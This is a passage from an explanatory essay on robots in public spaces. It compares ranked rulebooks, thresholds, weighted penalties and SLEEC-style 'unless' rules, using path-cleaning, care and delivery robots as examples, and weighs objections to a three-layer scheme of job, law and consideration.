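Ranking single rules also keeps the original fault, on a smaller scale. The council ranks not blocking people above working hours, so the robot would choose D even if D meant finishing three hours late and A would block the wheelchair user for only one second.

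### Setting thresholds

The council could instead keep the law first but tolerate small breaches. Suppose it ignores up to ten seconds on private land and up to five minutes of lateness. For a rule with threshold γ, the robot compares max(*r*(*x*) − γ, 0) rather than the raw score *r*(*x*). With B unavailable, A, C and D all score zero on the law. The robot rejects A because it blocks the wheelchair user, and may choose either C or D.

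The thresholds also change what happens when there is no glass and B is available. All four options now count as legal, and C and D get the whole path clean, so they beat B. The robot will drive onto private land to clean ten metres that it could have left uncleaned. The council meant to excuse small breaches only when there was no good alternative, but the thresholds permit them every day. Transport Systems Catapult made the same objection to giving self-driving cars leeway on speed limits.

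The council could fix this by adding a new rule, just above cleaning, that counts every second on private land and every minute of lateness. The robot would then choose B when it could, and C or D otherwise. But the rule isn't at the bottom, so it reverses an existing preference, and adding it isn't one of the three permitted extensions. A company that received the first rulebook from a regulator couldn't make this change.

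The same problem remains beyond the threshold. If C took 11 seconds and D ran six minutes late, both would count as illegal, and the robot would choose A no matter how long it blocked her.

Choosing a threshold is also hard, as Wongpiromsarn's example shows. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a group of people is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody steps out whatever the car does. Slowing down adds to that chance, because people may think the car is giving way.

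| Car's action | Chance of a collision | Speed at impact | Drawback otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake hard and stop | 0 | – | Delay and discomfort |
| Keep going, 1 metre out of lane | 0 | – | Leaves the lane |

If the council of this imaginary town accepts a collision risk of one in 1,000, the car should keep going. If it accepts only a lower risk, the car should brake hard or move over, depending on whether the threshold for leaving the lane is below one metre. If the threshold instead applies to the worst possible impact and falls between the two impact speeds, the car should slow gently. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, but the impact slightly slower. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone. Her method usefully makes the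 choice of threshold explicit, but someone still has to justify it.

### Weighing the scores

The remaining remedy is to add everything up. Suppose the council gives the robot 1 penalty point for each second it blocks someone, half a point for each metre left uncleaned, 2 points for each second on private land and 4 points for each minute of lateness. A then gets 20 points, B 5, C 10 and D 8. The robot chooses B, or D if there is glass on the path.

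The next table compares the methods, using the settings above. In the last column, carrying on would block the wheelchair user for only three seconds.

| Method | All four options | B unavailable | B unavailable, three-second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, law first | B | A | A |
| Single rules | B | D | D |
| Law first, with thresholds | C or D | C or D | C or D |
| Weights | B | D | A |

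Only the weighted robot changes its choice when the block gets shorter. This seems right, because most people would rather wait three seconds than have the robot break a rule for them.

The drawback of weights is that enough of a small benefit can outweigh a serious harm. At these weights, 250 metres of clean path are worth 125 points. If A and B were the only options, the robot would block the wheelchair user for two minutes to clean them. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, quoted by Iowa State University, objects to weights on these grounds: "Safety shouldn't be balanced against other goals". She also complains that a single total hides the reasons for a decision. Her first objection is convincing when somebody could get hurt, but less so for a short delay and a dirty path, which people trade against each other all the time.

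Engineers sometimes use very unequal weights to imitate a ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) does this for four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Solving for one tier after another would take too long for a planner that has to update ten times a second. Solving for the weighted sum of all four took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. The planner also records how far it broke each rule, which partly answers the complaint about hidden reasons.

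Hajieghrary and colleagues admit that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one. Their planner also squares each breach before weighing it, so the penalty for exceeding a limit by a centimetre is only a ten-thousandth of the penalty for exceeding it by a metre. Small breaches of even the safety rules therefore carry almost no penalty. In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, the planner kept to 16 safety and regulatory rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers. But its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower, and it drove onto unsuitable surfaces more often.

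Combining ranking and weights makes sense for the path cleaner, and rulebooks allow this through aggregation. A rule against hitting people should come first and never be traded off against the others. Below it, the council can give the rules on blocking, cleaning, private land and working hours equal rank and add up their weighted scores. The robot could then spend a few seconds on a driveway to avoid a long enough block. The council still has to choose the weights, and could ask residents concrete questions, such as how much dirty path they would accept to spare a wheelchair user a 20-second wait.

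The weights for the two legal rules need someone's permission, though. The council may be able to relax its own working hours, but it can't let the robot use somebody else's driveway. If the owner refuses, staying off the driveway should join the rule against hitting people in the top rank, and the robot should wait for the wheelchair user and clear the glass two minutes late.

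## Rules with exceptions: writing "unless" into a robot's instructions

The council could write each exception into the rule it modifies instead of ranking its rules. The Highway Code does this for drivers, who may cross a solid white line to pass a slow cyclist.

Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have turned this style of drafting into a method for writing what they call SLEEC rules for robots, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns the rules cover. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of lawyers, ethicists, developers, regulators and users writes them. The group starts with a broad principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy, and looks for something concrete to stand in for it, such as asking for the person's assent. It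 then checks that the robot can do this, for instance through speech recognition, and writes a rule. If the group can't agree on a workable set of rules, the developer should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", often with a time limit. An "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces the rule's requirement in stated circumstances. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report that the lawyers, ethicists and others who helped design the format strongly preferred it to "if, then, else", mainly because rules with several exceptions were easier to read.

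### The curtain rule

The standard example is a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them anyway.

| The user is | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed and not highly distressed | Leaves them closed and explains |
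| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens the curtains |

The first defeater protects her privacy, and the second puts her distress ahead of it.

A computer needs an exact meaning for "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading it as "or". On this reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that Ana attends or she is in Rome. This leaves open whether she attends if she is in Rome, which is sensible because she might join remotely.

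A rule is harder to formalise when it has a second "unless". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, point out that "*p* or *q* or *r*" isn't equivalent to "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". Let *p* mean that the robot opens the curtains, *q* that the user is undressed and *r* that she is highly distressed. If she is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the robot has obeyed the first formula and broken the second. Neither formula captures the rule, because the order of terms joined by "or" doesn't matter, whereas the second "unless" is an exception to the first.

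Assadi and Inverardi therefore replace "unless" with a chain of conditions that the robot checks in order. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If she is not dressed and not highly distressed, it leaves them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. This short version leaves out the spoken explanation, which an engineer would have to put back.

The correction doesn't change when the curtains open, because Troquard and colleagues also translate "in which case", and their full formula gives the actions in the table. But the two approaches can still differ on longer rules. Troquard and colleagues count a later defeater only if all the earlier ones apply, while Calinescu and colleagues follow the last defeater that applies, whether or not the earlier ones do.

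De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) give a rule for a rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. When a patient isn't exercising, the robot shows him the next exercise, unless he did too few repetitions (encourage him), unless it has already encouraged him (ask what he wants), unless the exercise has caused a physical problem (suspend the session and alert a nurse). Suppose he hurts his knee and stops early, before the robot has encouraged him. On the first reading the robot encourages him to continue, and on the second it alerts the nurse. The researchers use the first reading. They chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that other software should deal with severe problems. A nurse reading the rule might still expect the robot to call her.

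The robot also has to decide who counts as "dressed" or "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi give each kind of garment a score and require a total of 0.8. A sock and a hat come to 0.23, so someone wearing only those counts as undressed. The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and opens the curtains when the estimate exceeds 0.6. A fever could presumably raise several of these readings in someone who is calm.

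### Checking a set of rules

People with different concerns write these rules, so the rules may not fit together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines several faults that software can check for.

A rule is redundant if deleting it wouldn't allow the robot to do anything new. Suppose one rule tells the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second tells it to signal as soon as it gets such a request, with the same exception, and a third tells it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. The first rule is then redundant, but it wouldn't be if the third allowed 40 minutes.

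In a vacuous conflict, the robot can never obey a rule once it applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request.

A situational conflict arises only in particular circumstances. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the ban covers all the remaining time. If it comes five minutes after the call, the robot can wait for the ban to end and open the curtains in time. People reading the two rules separately could easily miss the conflict.

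The process-based checker translates each rule into a process that describes the sequences of events the rule allows, with a "tock" marking each unit of time. A program called FDR then checks the rules in pairs for a sequence after which the robot can't obey both. Engineers can also use it to compare a robot's design with the rules. In one example, a care robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall, and the software returns a sequence in which five minutes pass before the robot calls for help, although the rule allows only four.

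The logic-based checker, LEGOS, turns the whole set of rules into formulas and searches for a history of timed events that satisfies them. To test for redundancy, it looks for a history that breaks one rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant. To test for a vacuous conflict, it looks for a history in which the rule applies and the robot obeys the whole set. To test for a situational conflict, it looks for a history in which the robot has broken nothing so far, but one rule now requires something that another blocks. LEGOS can catch faults that involve three rules, like the redundant curtain rule, that checking rules in pairs would miss, but it doesn't find every kind of situational conflict.

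LEGOS can also test a set of rules against people's aims. A set is over-restrictive if it forbids something the robot should be able to do, and insufficient if it allows something the robot should not do.

### What the checkers found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS on 233 rules from nine projects. In less than a minute per project, it found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules and no vacuous conflicts. It also found 38 genuine cases in which the rules failed to prevent something undesirable, with at least one in every project. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, which probably explains the absence of vacuous conflicts and makes finding the 20 situational ones more impressive. But they also co-wrote the paper, so we don't know how well outsiders would manage with the software.

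Calinescu and colleagues give an example of two conflicting rules for a home-care robot. The robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot has to break one of the rules. The process-based checker found this conflict. LEGOS found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who can't agree to it.

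The repaired rule shortens the ban to one minute and applies it only if the person is responsive. This solves both problems, but once the minute is over, neither rule stops the robot from calling against her wishes, even if there is no fire.

People have to settle the conflicts that software finds. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The software, LEGOS, found a conflict when the patient limited her consent while the system was tracking her outdoors. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system, so they agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it and drop the restriction on outdoor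 tracking. No patient took part in the negotiation, and one might well have objected to the result.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues built software that applies the rules while the robot is running. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". An enforcer evaluates the rules to determine what the robot must do. An executor translates this into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans. The operator can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

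Nine rules for the rehabilitation robot were tested with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the software chose the expected action every time. But the test program supplied the conditions directly, so the result doesn't show whether a robot could tell a tired patient from an injured one. The exercise rule was also demonstrated on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype can't yet handle time limits.

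The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds, of which evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds. A path cleaner moving at one metre per second would travel about eight centimetres during the full delay. That is short enough to give way to somebody several metres away, but emergency braking should have its own faster system.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluating about 300 clauses took up to 300 milliseconds. Censi and colleagues expected a self-driving car to need about 200 rules. If each had three clauses, evaluating them all could take over a second on this trend, which is far too slow.

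Checking rules in advance is harder still, because the software has to consider conditions that may or may not hold. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. A running robot avoids this problem because its sensors have already detected which conditions hold.

### Three rules for the path cleaner

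Nobody seems to have written SLEEC rules for a path cleaner, but it isn't hard to draft some. Suppose the council allows the robot to work from 7 am to 8 pm. Here is one rule for each of Loke's layers:

| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Job | When the robot finds glass, then sweep within 10 minutes |
| Law | When permitted hours end, then do not sweep for 11 hours |
| Consideration | When someone approaches on a narrow path, then give way within 5 seconds |

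At 7.55 pm, the robot finds broken glass. Before it can sweep, a wheelchair user comes the other way, and the robot gives way to her. By the time she has passed, it is 8 pm. The job rule now requires the robot to sweep by 8.05, while the law rule forbids it to sweep until morning. The robot has broken no rule so far, but it must now break one. This is a situational conflict, since the same two rules don't conflict at 3 pm.

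The council could repair it with a defeater in the job rule:

*When the robot finds glass, then sweep within 10 minutes, unless 10 minutes or less of permitted time remain, in which case call a human cleaner within 10 minutes.*

At 7.55 the robot would call a cleaner. It could still sweep up the glass itself if the path cleared before eight, but it would no longer have to.

The more obvious fix is to add "unless there is glass on the path" to the law rule, so that the robot can work late. This works badly because the software checks the condition only when the rule comes into force, at 8 pm. If there is glass on the path then, the ban does not apply at all that night, and the robot may sweep at 3 am. If the robot first finds glass at 8.05 on its way back to the depot, the ban already applies and the conflict remains.

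A checker could miss another conflict, between the job and consideration rules. If 30 people pass every minute, the robot may spend so long giving way that it can't sweep within ten minutes. But the software treats "sweep" and "give way" only as names, so somebody has to specify that the robot can't do both at once. De Sanctis and colleagues do this for their care robot, for example by specifying that it must never open and close a door at the same time.

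### Exceptions or priorities?

Exceptions are easier to debate than the rankings and weights of a rulebook. A resident can read the repaired rule about glass and object that no cleaner is on duty at eight. She would find it much harder to say whether a minute of lateness deserves four penalty points. An exception can also introduce a new action, such as calling a cleaner, while a ranking only orders the options the robot already has.

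The main drawback, which Ramanayake and colleagues raised, is that nobody can foresee every exception. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and even if most of these don't matter, the people writing the rules have to notice the ones that do. Calinescu and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is "sufficient". A checker can find combinations in which the written rules clash, but it can't alert the council to a condition that nobody has written down, such as a flooded path.

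With a rulebook, the robot can compare any two options whose violation scores it can estimate, even in situations that nobody foresaw. The scores also reflect how badly each option breaks a rule. By contrast, the path cleaner's consideration rule applies in the same way whether the robot would block someone for three seconds or 20 minutes, unless the council adds another clause.

Using both methods probably makes sense. The council could write exceptions for common or serious cases that it can describe, and fall back on its rulebook when the rules conflict or give no answer.

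### Few cases from the street

Most of the published examples come from care and health. Of the nine projects that Feng and colleagues checked, four involved care or health and two involved cars. The others were a forest drone, a factory robot and a system for checking data-processing contracts. None was a delivery or cleaning robot.

Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that may film bystanders. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm unless somebody is nearby. If somebody is nearby, it flies home instead, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it may carry on filming. The last exception treats heat as a sign of fire, so on a hot enough summer afternoon the drone could film bystanders without any fire.

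Rules for the street are also harder to write because the robot has little information about the people it meets. Troquard and colleagues describe a post office that calls the next number in the queue unless someone further back has a disability and has asked for priority, and the person at the front has agreed to give way in such cases. The system then calls the person further back and thanks the other. This works because both customers stated their preferences beforehand, but the wheelchair user on the path has given the council no such information.

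## Objections to dividing behaviour into three layers

Rulebooks and SLEEC rules both deal with individual rules, and neither method requires assigning a rule to one of Loke's layers. Ranking whole layers against each other gave bad results. It is therefore fair to ask whether the division is worth keeping, and there are at least five objections to it.

### The layers overlap

One objection is that law and consideration overlap, so it is arbitrary to put a requirement in one layer and not the other. Legislators often turn good manners into law, as Florida did when it required delivery robots to give way to pedestrians. Loke concedes that local regulations might encode "societal expectations and cultural ethics". Courts also can't apply Britain's careless-driving offence without some idea of how decent drivers behave.

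An inspector in Florida who gave separate marks for each layer would penalise a robot twice for blocking one pedestrian. The meaning of open legal terms can also change. If robotaxis made up most of a city's traffic, courts might judge normal driving partly by what robotaxis do, and a company's software settings would then help define the standard the company has to meet. This is speculative, but it would give the company more influence over that standard than any single human driver has ever had.

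Still, two categories can overlap and be different. Fiedler, who studies the ethics of public robots at the Technical University of Berlin, writes in *What's appropriate?!* that the rules for robots in traffic allow sound signals only as warnings, so a robot on the street may not say "hello" without a special permit. Greeting people without one would be friendly but illegal, which is hard to describe if the two layers are merged.

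The distinction also determines who can do something about bad behaviour. A pedestrian can report a breach of the law to the authorities, but if the robot was only inconsiderate, she has to complain to the company or campaign for a new rule. The labels are still useful when they overlap, because a requirement can have two labels as long as the inspector counts each failure once.

### Safety, privacy and accountability

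A second objection is that some of the most important concerns belong to several layers or to none. Safety belongs to all three, since a crash like those at the Chicago bus shelters can be a failure in every layer. Loke himself puts unsafe but legal driving under good behaviour. If a manufacturer gave each layer to a different team, every team might assume that another was handling safety.

Privacy fits the three layers even less well. Delivery robots typically carry about 12 cameras, according to *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026). The robot needs cameras to do its job, the law may limit what the company records, and a considerate company would delete unneeded pictures of passers-by. But much of what can go wrong happens on a server after the robot has driven away, so people can't detect it by watching the robot. Loke leaves privacy and security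 to other writers.

Loke does discuss accountability, but separately from the layers. In *Robot-Friendly Cities*, he says that robots must be "individually identifiable" and may need operating licences. People who meet robots seem to want something similar. Høystad (2026), in *FIT Guidelines*, design guidelines from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, draws on interviews and design sessions about how people view robots they happen to encounter. She recommends showing the owner's name and a way to reach somebody who actually controls the robot, much as scaffolding carries a company's name and telephone number. Somebody should be available to answer whenever the robot is out, even at 11 pm.

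In a survey, 62 people rated AI-generated images of robots and accepted those that followed Høystad's guidelines significantly more than those that didn't. We can't learn from images how someone would feel if a real robot blocked her way, though a working telephone number would surely be useful to her.

The obvious remedy is a longer list. SLEEC has five categories (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Fiedler favours the six values that Brey and Dainow drew up for AI in general: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. The table shows roughly where each scheme would put four concerns.

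| Concern | Loke's layers | SLEEC's categories | The six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job | Job | None | None |
| Safety | All three | Legal and ethical, at least | Well-being |
| Privacy | Law and consideration | Several | Privacy |
| Accountability | Law, in part | Legal and ethical | Accountability |

SLEEC's categories overlap more than Loke's do. The rule about closing the curtains for someone undressed could be social, ethical, cultural or perhaps legal. This overlap does little harm, because the categories are meant mainly to remind the people writing the rules to consult more than lawyers. The six values have separate headings for privacy and accountability. But neither list includes the robot's job, so a robot could satisfy every heading without cleaning the path.

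The objection is right that safety is too important to spread over three lists. It is also right about accountability, because people need to know whom to ring when a robot breaks down on a ramp, however well it behaves. But a council can easily fix both problems while keeping the three layers. It can add a separate safety check, as the German panel did for its cleaning robots, and a list of the operator's duties, including what happens to the video.

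### Unfair norms and local norms

If the top layer requires a robot to follow social norms, the robot will follow the bad ones too. Fiedler imagines a Berlin park with joggers, cyclists and dog owners, two elderly women chatting on one bench and teenagers drinking to loud music on another. A robot that speaks to these people has to choose how to address them, and she thinks both obvious approaches fail.

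A robot could treat everybody alike, for example by always speaking German at a fixed volume and calling people "sir or madam". These norms suit some groups and exclude others, and Fiedler doubts that consulting the public would fix this. A robot could instead adapt to each person, but it might then speak German to elderly women and English to a person of colour because it assumes that person is foreign. Loke has a similar worry about robots that guess people's origins before greeting them.

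A robot can learn to discriminate even if nobody writes a discriminatory rule. If engineers train a delivery robot on video of a pavement where people step aside more readily for men in suits than for women with pushchairs, the robot may learn to do the same.

Norms also vary between countries, and Loke mentions a graver case than greetings. In the Moral Machine experiment, people from different countries preferred different choices in imaginary crashes where a self-driving car couldn't save everybody. He asks whether cars' default settings should therefore vary by place. It makes sense for a robot to follow the local custom about which side to pass people on. But if people somewhere preferred to save the rich, that would be evidence of their prejudice and wouldn't justify programming cars to do the same.

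The best reply is that being considerate doesn't require conformity. If the top layer concerns the interests of people nearby, the robot need not follow an unjust norm. Norms that only help people coordinate, such as keeping left, still matter.

Most public robots can also avoid Fiedler's dilemma by responding to what people do or ask for, without guessing who they are. A guide robot can show a choice of languages on its screen. The path cleaner can leave everybody as much room as a wheelchair needs, without working out who uses one. Fiedler herself says that robots should not analyse personal data to change how they treat individuals, but should still help people with their different needs. A robot can do both if people can tell it what they need.

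Fiedler goes further by encouraging engineers to build robots that defy established norms, including "queer robots" and "counter-stereotypical robots". This is reasonable for machines with a face or a voice, since their designers choose whether to repeat a stereotype, but it is less useful for a robot that cleans paths.

The reply doesn't settle who decides when people's interests conflict. A litter robot can work quietly for the women on the bench without taking anything from the teenagers, but a patrol robot that told the teenagers to leave would be taking sides. Fiedler admits that there is no final answer to what makes a norm just. If nobody else answers that question, the company's engineers will. The objection therefore defeats the top layer as *Robot-Friendly Cities* describes it, which is conformity to "societal norms and conventions". It is much weaker against Loke's other description,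 pro-social behaviour.

### Should the robot be there at all?

All three layers concern how a robot should behave once it is on the pavement, but people might not want it there even if it does its job, obeys every rule and stops for everybody. More courteous braking wouldn't fully address the complaint of Roberts, a Chicago pedestrian quoted by MyJoyOnline, who had to dodge a delivery robot and said it felt "a little off" to have to move on "the one strip reserved for walking".

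In October 2026, Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots on British pavements, which its spokesperson said "should be for people only" (reported by Business Matters). The charity had set out its case in June in *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter to the transport secretary. It argues that the pavement is the only safe route for many disabled people. Companies program the robots to stay on the pavement too, so neither side can make way where there is no room to pass. A wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby, and a guide dog is trained not to lead its owner into the road.

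The letter also criticises companies for deploying robots first and consulting later. It says Starship Technologies, the largest delivery robot operator, set up a hub at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents, councillors or the council's transport and planning officers. The council's electoral manager found it by accident while checking access to the building, which is also a polling station. If this is accurate, it contradicts the government's statement that the robots operate in partnership with local authorities.

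A trustee of the charity Living Streets questions whether the robots are needed. The charity's *Our pavements are not for sale* says that bicycles and e-bikes can already make deliveries without carbon emissions, but that they require human labour.

The legal scholar Kristen Thomasen argues more generally in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2020) that laws admitting robots to a public space affect how public it remains, and may benefit some people at the expense of others. She concludes that lawmakers should never put a robot's entry ahead of people's shared access to the space. Where a robot makes a space more accessible, they should avoid giving some people better access than others. On this view, a city must consider how admitting robots would affect the people already using the pavement before it sets permit conditions on speed and weight.

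### What the public thinks

The charity Living Streets cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and people with mobility issues. Business Matters notes that the charity gave neither the sample size nor the dates. Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale*, a page that helps people write to their council, repeats the four-in-five figure but says only "half of Britons" oppose the robots. The two figures for opposition may come from different polls, or from one poll if the 60% excludes people who were undecided. For example, if 50% were against, 33% in favour and 17% unsure, opponents would make up 60% of those with an opinion.

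Other surveys suggest more favourable views of robots. In *The Debate* (Moloney, 2026), Rory Daniels of the trade association techUK cites a Cambridgeshire County Council survey in which 93% of residents liked or loved their local robots. In YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, a survey of more than 1,700 British online shoppers in early 2025, 37% felt negative about robots delivering packages.

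These results don't necessarily conflict. Online shoppers are potential customers, and people in Cambridgeshire have had time to get used to the robots. Somebody can also find a robot charming and still think it belongs elsewhere. Majority opinion isn't enough to decide the matter. The wheelchair user still needs the dropped kerb even if 93% of residents love the robots. Nor would dislike among 60% of residents be a strong reason for a ban unless the robots do some harm.

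### The replies to the campaign

Miki Kuusi, Deliveroo's chief executive, told reporters that it is easy to list fears in theory, but that the robots "blend in" on real streets. That may be most people's experience, but it doesn't help people who can't get past them.

Starship told Warnes that moving a two-pound meal in a two-tonne car makes little environmental sense. That is true, but the trustee was comparing robots with bicycles. Daniels adds that the robots bring shopping and medicine to housebound people. He acknowledges problems with safety and accessibility, and wants a national framework that prioritises both.

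The government has taken a similar position. In a written answer from April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026), the transport minister Lord Hendy acknowledges "potential risks" and promises to reform the law. In September, the chancellor, John Healey, announced "sandboxing powers" to let businesses test pavement robots, among other technologies. Warnes, who obtained government emails under freedom of information law, reports that this followed years of lobbying by Starship. Living Streets fears that holding a consultation while robots are already on the streets will tend to lead to their approval.

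The charity Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of "selectively editing" the video and said that Green moved into the robot's path. Green replied that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she can't choose to avoid them. Even if Starship is right about who moved, only the robot had an alternative to using that piece of kerb.

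A defender of the layers can argue that permission to use the pavement is a legal requirement, so the middle layer already covers it. This works in Toronto, which has banned the robots, but it works badly in Britain, where the law is unclear. Even a clear law only establishes whether the robot has permission, not whether anyone should have given it. Loke acknowledged that robots "are not always welcome" on busy walkways, but he suggested solving this through regulation and better coordination among the robots.

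This objection therefore succeeds. A city can't use the layers to decide whether to admit robots, although it will want to know how often they block ramps. Høystad's work suggests a further test, which is whether a robot contributes something to the space it occupies, and not only to a paying customer. People's opinions varied a lot, but they commonly wanted robots to "earn their place" in this way. A path cleaner passes fairly easily because everyone who walks there gets a clean path, while a robot carrying one person's lunch is harder to justify.

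### Places that people make

The last objection is that engineers can't finish a robot's function first and add consideration later. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves distinguish a space, defined by its geometry and materials, from a place, which people form by what they do there. They draw on William H. Whyte, who observed where people sat, stopped and talked in plazas and streets. A station passage may be a corridor at eight in the morning and a concert venue at noon, when a busker sets up. Whether a robot is cleaning the passage well depends on how people are using it at the time.

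*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes how researchers added an "Ethical Layer" to a robot's existing controller. The layer's three modules generate possible actions, predict their results and evaluate them, and the layer then prevents or enforces an action.

A separate layer for consideration would probably handle one example from Pelikan and colleagues badly. Self-driving shuttle buses near a school kept blocking the road while parents were dropping off their children, and the parents honked at them. A cleverer manoeuvre might have helped a little, but the operators solved the problem by starting the service after the morning rush. Being considerate therefore meant changing the timetable, which was part of the job.

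Loke's layers can withstand this objection because they sort requirements without prescribing what to build first. A planner can think about the school run while writing the timetable, and somebody can still ask afterwards whether the bus carried its passengers and, separately, whether it held up the parents. Keeping the two questions separate helps, because anyone who wanted to catch the bus during the morning rush lost out.

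Pelikan and colleagues also reject the aim of minimising a robot's impact on a place, which Memmesheimer and colleagues adopted for their litter robot. They would rather explore robots that take part in social life, where appropriate, by greeting people, making requests or providing entertainment. Keeping out of the way seems the better aim for a litter robot, because people come to the park for other reasons. But Pelikan and colleagues accept that their ideas can also support the "purposeful absence" of robots, for instance during large events. Keeping a cleaning robot away from a street festival may well be the considerate choice, even though the robot does none of its job that day.

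Robots also change places in ways that can't be seen in a single encounter. Supermarkets in Finland painted waiting areas for delivery robots and put up signs forbidding bicycles there. Safety drivers on the shuttle buses carry clippers to cut the grass by the kerb, which can trigger an emergency stop. Each change is small, but together they start to adapt the street to the robots.

*Walking with Robots* considers the objection that public space can cope with a few clumsy robots. It replies that small frustrations still matter and that there may be far more robots in future. This seems right, though it implies that the problem is less urgent where robots are rare.

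Pelikan and colleagues base their framework on several field studies of delivery robots and shuttle buses over five years. They have used it in teaching and in talks with companies, but they describe this experience as informal and don't test whether the framework leads to better robots. Their examples still show that consideration has to influence the design from the start. If a council ordered a path cleaner as wide as the path and only later thought about pedestrians, a software update couldn't make room for a wheelchair to pass.
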